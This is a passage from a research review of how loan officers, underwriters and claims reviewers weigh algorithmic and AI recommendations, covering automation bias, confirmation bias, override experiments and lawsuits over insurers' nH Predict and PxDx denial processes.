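Investors overrode the AI more often when they saw explanations, rejecting 27.8% of the predictions that came with bars and 22.6% of those without (one sentence in the paper describes the difference the wrong way round). The two groups rated the AI's accuracy about the same. The bars seem to have drawn attention from the prediction to the characteristics behind it, which could help a loan officer who has better information about one of them. But the lasting increase in the influence of gender suggests that an explanation could also teach reviewers to hold a protected characteristic against applicants,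 and that they might continue to do so on files the model never scored. A game with lay investors can't show how often this happens in live lending.

Some related evidence comes from medicine. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Wysocki and colleagues found that participants deciding whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19 used an AI's explanations to justify their first decision, and kept that decision when the explanations contradicted it.

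### Checking an answer after seeing it

Many lenders and insurers rely on reviewers to check a model's answer after seeing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, studied how well people do this when they know little about the subject. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that GPT-4, a language model, was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its true accuracy was 75%. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving their final probabilities.

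Participants' own research made them more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half of the participants had received a list of research questions written by the model to help them check its work. They were right on 73% of questions, compared with 74% for those without the list. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer from the model.

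Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the model's answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming them shows little about whether its conclusion is right. In the severance loan case, a reviewer could confirm that the card payments were late and that the husband had no salary. The score already reflects both facts, so confirming them should hardly change the estimated risk of default.

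However, the experiment does not prove that seeing the model's answer caused a biased search. The questions were difficult, and the material online may have pointed towards some of the same wrong answers. To test this, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some participants to search without seeing the model's answer. They did separately recruit ten people to work without AI. This group was right on 73% of questions, about the same as the others, but its members' scores varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored lower than almost everyone. The model may have drawn people towards its own level of accuracy, raising the lowest scores and reducing the highest, but ten people are too few to show this.

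The confidence ratings also can't show whether participants looked mainly for pages that supported the model or found balanced material and read it one-sidedly, as in Rabin and Schrag's theoretical model. Mendel and colleagues studied search itself, though without AI. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, 13% of the participating psychiatrists looked for information that would confirm their first diagnosis and neglected opposing evidence, and those who did so were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

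In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether showing people arguments for both sides would help. Each of 192 online participants answered four questions and could discuss them freely with GPT-3.5, an older model whose initial answer was right on three of the four. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two model-written arguments, one for each possible answer.

These participants moved less towards the model's initial answer. Their odds on it rose about threefold on average, compared with fivefold in the other group. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% in the other group, but the planned analyses found no significant benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on questions that the model got wrong. Any such gain would have had a limited effect on overall accuracy, because the model was wrong on only one question in four.

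However, participants who read the arguments gave probabilities that were further from the truth on average, because they had become less confident in a model that was usually right. Showing both sides might therefore be more useful for referred cases, where the model makes more mistakes, than for a general queue.

### How to tell when trust in agreement has gone too far

The most direct test compares reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. Reviewers would record their own estimate, see the model output, and then say how likely they are to be right. If they are 90% sure when the model agrees with them but right only 78% of the time, they trust agreement too much. The test would also cover cases where the model disagrees, because a reviewer who is overconfident there too may be overconfident in general. A lender would need test files with known outcomes to measure accuracy.

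A second experiment could vary whether the model's evidence is independent of the reviewer's. One group of reviewers would learn that the model used the same income field they had just read, and another that it used separate bank records. Agreement with the model should reassure the second group more. If both groups become equally confident, reviewers are treating repeated evidence as new support, the error Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

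Researchers could test whether reviewers read explanations selectively by randomly varying whether a bar in the explanation supports or contradicts the reviewer's prior belief, while keeping the bars the same length. This would separate selective reading from the tendency to remember whatever is most prominent. The prior beliefs would have to be equally strong in both directions, since firm beliefs should change less than tentative ones.

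The random-order experiment described earlier could also test whether seeing the model's output first narrows reviewers' search for evidence. Researchers would add files in which a single document, such as the pension letter, overturns the model's recommendation. If reviewers who saw the output first open that document less often than the other reviewers, the output has narrowed their search.

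## Field experiments and loan records from lenders

Field studies track trained staff's decisions on real loans and whether the borrowers repay, so they can show whether human review improves financial results over the model alone. But they rarely record what a reviewer thought before seeing the model's output, so it is harder than in a laboratory to establish why a reviewer made a good or bad decision.

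Much depends on what information the reviewer has that the model lacks. Economists use the term hard information for facts that fit easily into a database, such as income or missed payments. Soft information is what someone learns by talking to a borrower or watching a business, such as whether an owner's explanation for a bad month is believable, and it can't easily be turned into a number. In the severance loan, the pension letter is hard information that the form had no field for. The adviser's impression of how carefully the couple plan their spending would be soft information.

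### Overrides in two microloan experiments

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation or did not. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, by an amount that varied across these four conditions.

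In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gains came from fairly few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing the rationale did not substantially raise the number of overrides, but it made them more selective. Decisions were worse when evaluators overrode the algorithm too often. Lu did not say how large these effects were.

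Overrides can help at first and then do harm. Suppose an algorithm makes the right recommendation on 90 of 100 applications. If an evaluator overrides the eight most doubtful recommendations, and six of them are wrong, the number of correct decisions rises to 94. If the evaluator then overrides 20 more, and only two of them are wrong, the number falls to 78.

Overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right, but the share that must be right for them to be profitable can be very different. The lender in the severance example earns €1,000 on a good loan and loses €9,000 on a default, so overriding declines pays only if more than 90% of the borrowers approved repay. Overriding approvals pays if more than 10% of the people refused would have defaulted.

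Wang and colleagues found that when the algorithm contradicted itself, evaluators were more likely to override it, and to do so at the right time. Lu explains that an algorithm contradicts itself when the factors it highlights seem inconsistent with each other or with the case. Suppose the explanation for the severance loan listed an income of zero as the main reason to decline and a recent deposit of €45,000 as a point in the couple's favour. People with no income don't usually receive €45,000, so one of these inputs probably misdescribes the couple, and the reviewer has a reason to find out where the money came from. A good payment record alongside high debts would not be a contradiction, because both can be true, and the model is designed to weigh factors that point in opposite directions.

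Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm more when their general way of deciding differed from its own, but this did not lead to better decisions. This fits the theory of combining estimates, in which a second opinion is useful for the independent information it contains. An evaluator who simply weights income less than the algorithm does will often disagree with it, and may be wrong each time.

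The evidence on self-contradiction is weaker than the evidence on showing the rationale, because the researchers chose who saw a rationale but not which applications produced contradictions. An application that produces a contradiction may also be unusual in other ways that make the algorithm's mistake easier to spot.

Lu also reports that the overrides reduced wrongful declines without significantly increasing bad approvals. That would benefit applicants, but a lender would want to know how large an increase in bad approvals could have gone undetected, because with the gains and losses above, one bad approval costs as much as nine wrongful declines.

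In the second experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied the amount of information, whether a human evaluator took part and whether explanations were available. Evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only the extra information or only the explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone.

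Lu and Zhang attribute this to rethinking, in which evaluators connected newly shown facts with others they had overlooked. Some of these connections could correct the machine's mistakes. For example, an explanation might give a sudden rise in spending as a reason to decline, and a fuller file might show that the applicant had just moved house. The evaluator might not notice the spending without the explanation, and would need the fuller file to account for it.

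Reviewers can lower the default rate by declining profitable loans, so a lower rate does not always mean better decisions. Suppose a model approves 1,000 loans and 5% of them default. If reviewers decline 100 of these loans, each with an 8% risk of default, the default rate on the other 900 falls to about 4.7%. But with the gains and losses used above, the declined loans would have earned an average of €200 each. Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions, which suggests that their evaluators did more than become stricter.

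Rethinking also reduced the gender gap in decisions, though women may not have fared better as a result. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–Algorithmic Bias* that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about who repays.

Zhang and Lu worked on both experiments, so the two support each other less than unrelated studies would. Wang and colleagues report a general advantage for joint human-model decisions, while Lu and Zhang found one only when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations.

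### More discretion for suppliers who lend

Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which makes them lenders. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 such lenders that used a credit-scoring platform called Credit2B and had nearly 500,000 customers in total. The platform's neural network gave each customer a score and a recommended credit line. Many lenders had to include the recommendation in their approval paperwork, so departing from it was awkward.

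On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that started at the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. Over the next three months, the gap between actual lending and the recommendation grew by 18% more among these lenders than among the others. Their total lending did not change detectably. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

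The share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider. But this advantage came from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference to payment by listed companies or by private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that human discretion still helps with very opaque borrowers, but that models now cover many of the small companies that economists used to consider opaque.

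Lenders were more likely to write comments about the customers whose credit they adjusted most. According to one comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous enough to give it 45 days from the start. A model would have trouble scoring that promise, though a credit manager might give it too much weight.

Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Costello and colleagues measured how the payments and credit scores of each lender's December customers changed over the next two months. Lenders with the slider had shifted credit towards customers with lower scores, and a score that is unusually low in one month tends to recover. Some improvement could therefore have appeared even if these lenders had chosen low-scoring customers at random.

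The slider came with an email, a webinar and a banner that encouraged lenders to use their private knowledge. The experiment tested all of these together, so a lender that only relaxed its rules might see a smaller effect. The researchers did not preregister the groups of borrowers they compared, but they based the choice on earlier theories of lending.

The experiment did not measure anchoring, because both groups saw the recommended line. A slider that starts at the model's figure may well keep people close to it, and the researchers could have tested this by giving some lenders an empty box for the credit line instead. The platform also did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts customers owed.

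### Officers who approve what the model declined

The most detailed loan records come from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much the model could raise rates for riskier loans.

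In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. A model used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigned each application at random to an officer, who usually spent about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who had prepared the application. The officer made the final decision and wrote down the reasons.

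The officers were much more generous than the model. They approved an average credit line of ¥161,846, compared with the model's ¥126,947, and set lower interest rates and longer terms. The model had recommended declining 61% of the loans in the sample.

The average loan earned ¥13,153 under the officers' decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have earned ¥12,109 under the model's recommendations, so the officers increased average profit by about 9%. However, the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

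The estimate of the model's profit is open to question. In the paper's worked example, the model recommends a credit line of ¥100,000 and the officer approves ¥200,000 at a lower interest rate. The borrower draws ¥100,000, and the lender makes ¥5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the model's smaller limit, which would have earned ¥3,491. They credit the officer with the difference of ¥2,442, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

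But the model's terms earn more per yuan lent, at 7.0% compared with 5.9%. If the company had lent the other ¥50,000 to someone else on the model's terms, it would have made ¥6,982 in total, more than it made on the officer's terms. The method counts that money as earning nothing, so officers can appear to add value simply by lending more.

For loans that the model would have declined, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would instead have lent to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate, and that these borrowers would have repaid just as the actual ones did. The comparison therefore leaves out any benefit from avoiding bad borrowers. This matters less here than elsewhere because the company nearly always recovers at least the principal, including by contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates.

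The researchers were more interested in when officers add value than in how much they add on average. The table shows how the officers' added profit differed between loans with and without each feature, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. A difference of 0.37 points is ¥370 on a loan of ¥100,000.

| Feature of the loan or decision | What the researchers take it to indicate | Share of loans | Difference in added profit |
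|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | Soft information | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment on business prospects | Soft information | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comment on support from family | Soft information | 13% | +0.46 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | Soft information | 15% | +0.44 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | Soft information | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | Agency problem | 5% | −1.00 |
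| Application prepared in a remote area | Agency problem | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | Agency problem | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | Algorithm aversion | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the model has processed | Algorithm aversion | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval at a peak hour | Fatigue | 26% | −0.23 |
| Approval around a holiday | Fatigue | 5% | −0.38 |

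An agency problem arises when an employee's interests differ from the employer's. For example, an officer may favour an applicant from their home area, or approve a weak application to keep up with colleagues, whose progress the company displayed on a large screen.

The soft information in the comments is often specific. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now complete. These are reasons to interpret a figure differently from the model. But officers may also write longer comments about borrowers they already like, so a comment's length can't show whether the information came before the opinion.

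The evidence on algorithm aversion is the least convincing, because whether a borrower has loans elsewhere doesn't measure the officer's attitude to the model. Officers may add less value when borrowers have other loans because several debts are hard to assess, even if the officers trust the model as much as usual. Chen and colleagues reply that they compare two decisions on the same loan, so the borrower's characteristics cancel out. But the difference between those decisions can depend on how complicated the borrower's finances are.

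A request for documents is just as ambiguous. An officer who asks for a bank statement that the model has already processed may distrust the model without good reason, or may have noticed something odd and want to check the input. When the researchers included all twelve features in one analysis, the results for document requests and business prospects were no longer statistically significant. In another check, they assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit, unless the model's limit was lower. Under this assumption, two of the five soft-information results, all three agency results and one of the four results on aversion and fatigue remained significant.

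In July 2024, the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and their recent default rates when evaluating them. Comments about business prospects and family support were then more strongly linked to added profit, and the penalties for shared origins and remote areas shrank. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion grew, and those they attribute to fatigue became significant for the first time. They suggest that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended more on the quality of their decisions.

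That explanation is possible, but the company separated its lending department from its sales department around the same time. The researchers also left out loans that borrowers had not finished repaying, which probably removed more of the later loans, especially those with longer terms. A comparison between halves of one year can't separate these changes from the effect of the new evaluation.

### Lending without a reviewer

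Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that automated underwriting at an American car lender produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. According to slides the researchers presented in 2021, the lender introduced the automated system in 2013 and randomly split some two million applications about equally between it and human underwriters, which led to about 140,000 loans.

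The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more and had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower. Their interest rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher, which explains some of the extra profit. About 40% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate their final profit. Among finished loans, the machine's profit advantage was similar, at 2.8 points.

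The experiment compared human underwriting with machine underwriting, so it did not test human review of a model's output. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the human underwriters used written guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the machine put the risk factors into an equation. Sorting borrowers into tiers is a form of coarsening. An experiment with loan specialists, described later, tests coarsening more directly. The results give a benchmark for what a lender might achieve without reviewers, and a lender that keeps reviewers should check whether they do better.

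Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did much worse on risky and complex loans, while the machine's performance stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for lenders that automate the easy cases and refer the hard ones to people.

However, loans can be hard to assess for different reasons. Jansen and colleagues count a loan as complex if predictions based on its recorded data tend to be far off. People have trouble combining many risk factors, so a machine should do relatively well on such loans. The severance loan is hard because the recorded data are wrong, so someone who reads the pension letter has the advantage.

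### Red flags and further enquiry

Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a striking figure can both distort a loan officer's judgement and lead the officer to useful information. He studied a Chinese small-business lender that used no algorithm from 2011 to 2015. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random and charged everyone about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend.

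Liu's 2020 working paper covers more than 30,000 loans and 28 loan officers. He trained one model to predict repayment and used it to shift larger loans towards borrowers who were more likely to repay. On loans not used to train the model, this raised the lender's estimated profit by at least 38%. He also trained a model for each officer to predict how large a loan that officer would approve. In the repayment model, 147 variables were useful, but each officer used only 25 to 56.

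Officers approved loans that were too small for borrowers with very bad figures in their accounts. Such figures appeared in the accounts of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If 10% of all borrowers default, a very bad figure should raise the estimated risk to about 16.5%. It is a warning sign, but many borrowers who have one still repay.

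Yet officers also gathered more soft information after seeing a striking figure, mainly by phoning the borrower. Liu argues that a call is most valuable in these cases. An officer who sees a jump in cash flow needs to know whether the business has grown or a customer has paid a large old bill, whereas asking about ordinary cash flow would change little. In the published version, Liu describes striking figures as red flags that show officers where to look.

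Liu could not listen to the calls, so he measured soft information as the part of an officer's decision that the hard information did not predict. This part could also include whims and mistakes, but it predicted loan outcomes, which pure noise would not do. That test is not conclusive, though, because the size of a loan may itself affect how easy it is to repay.

A red flag or a self-contradicting explanation can direct a reviewer's limited time to the part of a file where new information is most likely to change the decision. The risk is that an alarmed reviewer will ask only questions that could confirm the alarm. Liu's data show that officers learned more after a red flag, but not whether they looked equally hard for favorable and unfavorable information.

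### Applicants who never get a loan

A lender can't observe whether a declined applicant would have repaid, so a reviewer who declines too many creditworthy applicants can look excellent in the lender's records.

Randomly assigning applications to loan officers partly solves this problem. Suppose a strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants, and 5% of those borrowers default, or three people. A lenient officer approves 80 of 100 similar applicants, and 8% default, or an average of 6.4 people. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, the 20 extra borrowers account for 3.4 defaults, a rate of 17%. If the lender breaks even at a 10% default rate, it loses money on these extra loans, even though the lenient officer's overall default rate is only 8%. The strict officer was right to decline this group, although 83% of its members would have repaid.

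This method gives no information about the 20 applicants whom both officers declined. To learn about them, a lender would have to approve some at random and accept the likely losses, or estimate their repayment from that of similar borrowers. The estimate will be wrong if the officers declined people for reasons that aren't in the records, such as an evasive answer in a meeting.

The method also requires records of how many applicants each officer declined. Chinese data-protection law prevents the company that Chen and colleagues studied from keeping information about rejected applications. They argue that the missing cases don't matter, because officers there rarely declined an application that the model had approved. The model and the officer had therefore both declined most of the missing applicants.

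This defence is reasonable for measuring how much officers gain or lose by departing from the model, but not for studying automation bias. The records omit cases in which an officer sees good evidence that a recommended decline is wrong but follows it anyway. They also can't show how often officers accepted the model's declines. Although 61% of the approved loans were overrides, officers may still have followed most of the model's recommendations to decline.

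Jansen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by randomly assigning applications to two complete processes, so they can compare profit on the resulting loans without knowing what would have happened with the other applicants. But only about 7% of applications became loans. The lender had to compete with others for each loan from a car dealership, and people and the machine offered different interest rates, so they probably attracted different kinds of borrowers. Liu avoids the problem by changing only the sizes of loans the lender had already approved, so his 38% excludes any gain from better approval decisions.

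### Incentives that look like bias

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 14% and recommends declining the loan, but two loan officers both believe the risk is 9%. One earns a bonus for each approval and overrides the model. The other expects blame if an override goes wrong and follows the model. The first might seem averse to the algorithm and the second biased towards it, although their estimates of the applicant's risk are the same.

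Jansen and colleagues found a clear case of such incentives. The lender imposed restrictions and higher interest rates on risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters accepted unusually risky borrowers just below this limit and charged them less than the machine did. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Underwriters who want to win a loan have a good reason to stay just below the limit, where they can still offer a competitive rate, so the cluster of loans there does not by itself show that they anchored on 125%.

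Competition may also explain an apparent failure of judgement in Costello and colleagues' experiment. Customers who bought from many suppliers had worse payment records with lenders who had the slider, but those lenders' total orders grew by 68% more than other lenders' did. The lenders may have knowingly accepted late payments in return for sales, although the order figures cover all their customers, so the extra sales may not have come from the risky ones.

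Asking officers to estimate the risk separately from making the decision would help distinguish mistaken beliefs from the effects of incentives. None of these lenders' records contain such an estimate from before the officer saw a model's output. The officers in Zhejiang received the AI's report before they met the applicant, so nobody knows how large a loan they would have approved without it. Liu's officers and the car lender's underwriters worked without a model, so their decisions are useful for comparison but can't show anchoring on a model's output. The microloan experiments compared joint decisions with decisions by one side alone. This comparison shows whether working together helped, but not how much weight each evaluator gave the algorithm.

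### Comparison with the laboratory

The field and laboratory results agree most closely that information the model lacks is valuable. Clinical histories that the AI had not used helped the radiologists, and lenders gained from using discretion with opaque companies and from loan officers' knowledge of families and lawsuits.

The studies agree less on whether people can use that information without losing the benefit of the model. Seeing a model's output did not improve overall results for Rastogi and colleagues' online workers, who had facts the model lacked, or for the professionals in the European lending experiment. Both microloan experiments, however, found joint decisions that were better than the model's own. Their evaluators worked on familiar cases, and the successful overrides were few and targeted the model's errors, whereas many laboratory tasks give people no clue about which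 predictions are wrong.

The results on explanations conflict more directly. In Bauer and colleagues' lending game, explanations led investors to reject more predictions and to give gender more weight afterwards. In the microloan experiments, explanations hardly changed the number of overrides, and they narrowed the gender gap when combined with rich information. The investors were laypeople who had to learn from the explanation which characteristics mattered, so they had little basis for questioning it. The loan evaluators already had views about what makes a good borrower and could use the explanation to find cases where the algorithm was wrong.

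The findings on pay also conflict. The loan officers in the Indian experiment alternated less between approvals and rejections when their pay depended on accuracy, but in Zhejiang a greater emphasis on loan quality seemed to reduce some mistakes and increase others. The Indian officers worked without a model, so accuracy pay only gave them a reason to read each file more carefully. An officer with a model can respond to the same incentive by trusting the model more or by trying harder to outdo it, and experienced officers may prefer the latter. One in Zhejiang told Chen and colleagues that officers with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model.

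## Audits, surveys and case reports from insurance

There is much less evidence from insurers than from lenders. No published experiment seems to have measured how far underwriters or claims handlers move from their own estimates when they see a model's output. The closest is a field study of doctors who decide workers' compensation cases. The rest of the evidence consists of audits and experiments on insurance judgement without a model, two American lawsuits in which the parties dispute the central facts, and complaints from claims staff.

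### The nearest field study

In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022) studied a workers' compensation programme that covers 40% of Chile's population. Its doctors decide whether a medical visit is work-related, and if it is, the insurance pays in full. The programme introduced a computerised recommendation system in stages, which let the researchers compare decisions with and without it. They found that its alerts improved the doctors' decisions.

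This is the strongest evidence from insurance, because the doctors were deciding real cases. But doctors can improve on average while still showing some biased deference to the alerts. Suppose a doctor working alone decides 80 of 100 cases correctly. The alerts lead the doctor to correct 12 of the 20 mistakes, but also to reverse five decisions that were right, so the total rises to 87. A staged rollout can measure the net gain of seven, but identifying the five new mistakes requires a record of what the doctor would have decided alone.

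Other studies of AI in insurance address different questions. Xing Liu's *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (2024) analyses a large randomised experiment at a Chinese insurance agency, but the agents were sales staff and the AI estimated customers' demand for insurance, not their risk. *Decision-Aware Predictive Model Selection for Workforce Allocation* (2024) accounts for differences in underwriters' judgement when assigning work, but does not test what causes them. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) tests an AI system on synthetic applications from small businesses and leaves the question of when to involve a person to future work.

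### How much underwriters disagree without a model

In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same case independently, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote the book *Noise*, and two of them ran such an audit at an insurance company. According to *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between adjusters' payouts on identical claims. A 55% difference, measured against the average of the two prices, means that one underwriter charges €7,250 and another €12,750.

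Managers seem to be unaware of this. In the book's survey of 828 senior executives from various industries, the median estimate of how much expert judgements vary was 10%. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman recalls that executives at the insurance company also expected about 10%. Organisations often assign cases to professionals arbitrarily (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016, *Noise*), so a customer's price can depend on who receives the file.

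Pui and Feddersen, in *So, You Think You Can Underwrite?*, report an even larger difference. Underwriters expected an average colleague's price to differ from their own by 27%, but the actual difference was as high as 79%. The article doesn't give the number of underwriters or explain how it calculated the difference, so the two audits are hard to compare.

Large disagreements between underwriters strengthen the case for relying on a model. If prices roughly follow a bell curve, a median difference of 55% implies a standard deviation of about 58% of the average price. An underwriter's typical error must be at least that large, and will be larger if underwriters also share some mistakes. If a pricing model's typical error were 30% and its errors were independent of the underwriter's, the best weight on its price would be about 0.8, so an underwriter who moved most of the way to the model's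 price would be using it well.

However, a noise audit can't detect anchoring, and anchoring could make its results look better. Suppose every underwriter sees the same model price and gives it a weight of 0.6. The median difference between their prices falls from 55% to 22%, whether or not the model's price is accurate. An insurer that judged its pricing model by how closely underwriters agreed could mistake a shared error for better judgement.

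Pui and Feddersen also describe how large risks reach a second underwriter. A model proposes a figure, and the first underwriter adjusts it and refers the case to a colleague. They argue that this colleague often looks for information that confirms existing beliefs and gives too much weight to whatever the first underwriter highlighted, such as the loss history. This is plausible, but they present no data on it. The second underwriter may also count the model's figure twice, because the first underwriter's price already reflects it.

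### Renewal prices and deductibles

Last year's price could easily be an anchor when an underwriter renews a policy. *Behavioral Biases in Underwriting* (Voralia, 2015), a presentation from the reinsurer Swiss Re, illustrates anchoring with a renewal. The underwriter learns that the insurer needs a rate of 0.070% of the insured value to meet its profit target and 0.064% to break even, or €70,000 and €64,000 on a building insured for €100 million. The slides show only that the resulting quotes "varied", which is not evidence of anchoring. Both rates are relevant to the decision, so an underwriter who quotes close to 0.070% may simply be trying to meet the target.

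A proper test would tell underwriters, at random, that last year's rate was 0.060% or 0.080%. Their quotes could reasonably differ, because a customer who paid 0.080% last year is more likely to accept 0.075% now. The test should also ask underwriters for the expected cost of claims, and explain that last year's rate came from a flat tariff that ignored the building's risks. If underwriters who saw the higher rate then expected claims to cost more, the difference would be due to anchoring.

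Shapira and Venezia tested insurance professionals in experiments from the 2000s on deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Participants played insurance sellers who competed for customers and set prices for policies with and without a deductible. American MBA students in the experiments charged an average of $181.30 for full cover, $125.60 with a $60 deductible and $87.50 with a $120 deductible.

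These discounts are far too large unless nearly everyone makes a claim. Suppose one customer in five has a loss each year, always of more than $120. A $60 deductible then saves the insurer an average of $12 per customer, and a $120 deductible saves $24. The students instead cut their prices by $55.70 and $93.80. Shapira and Venezia conclude that the students anchored on the deductible, subtracting most of it from the full price and neglecting the chance of no claim.

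The professionals, who had at least five years' experience, were less prone to this mistake and priced the policies closer to expected payments. Shapira and Venezia credit the professionals' experience, but the professionals were also taking advanced insurance courses, and anyone who has learned how to price a deductible can avoid this error. A claims handler has no such formula for deciding how much to trust a fraud score, so the result does not show that experience protects against anchoring on a model.

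### nH Predict and length of stay

Health insurers' reviews of whether to pay for care have attracted the most public attention. The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on similar earlier patients. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, uses it for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people. In November 2023, patients' families and estates sued, alleging that the company used the program in place of doctors to deny care.

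*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that supports the plaintiffs' concerns, describes the lead case, that of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The article also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An employee whose patient stayed six days longer than predicted would then have to offset those days with shorter-than-predicted stays for other patients.

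UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of reviewers. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help decide when to review whether care is still necessary. They can approve care, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. Only the doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

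Even on this account, the program could affect who loses coverage. If a patient has a predicted stay of 17 days, the coordinator may schedule a review for day 15, while a similar patient with a predicted stay of 30 days may not have one until day 28. The first patient's case can therefore reach a doctor almost two weeks earlier. The doctor might then judge the medical notes without bias, but the model would still have determined when the doctor saw them.

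The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that is the share of denied patients who appealed, then out of 10,000 denials, 20 led to an appeal and 18 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include documents that the first reviewer never had. The newsletter cites a federal investigation in which Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of appealed denials that naviHealth had processed, but this figure also covers only denials that were appealed.

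A magistrate judge's *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth hired naviHealth and started using nH Predict at the same time, new staff, review procedures or incentives could have raised the denial rate without anyone anchoring on a prediction.

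The surviving claims concern breach of contract and depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The March order did not resolve whether nH Predict decides coverage, but it required UnitedHealth to produce documents on the program's purpose and on how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who make care recommendations. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the parties were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

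### PxDx and denials in batches

Cigna's PxDx process, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's policy does not list the diagnosis as a reason for the treatment, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can approve a denial. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) summarises a ProPublica investigation, which reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

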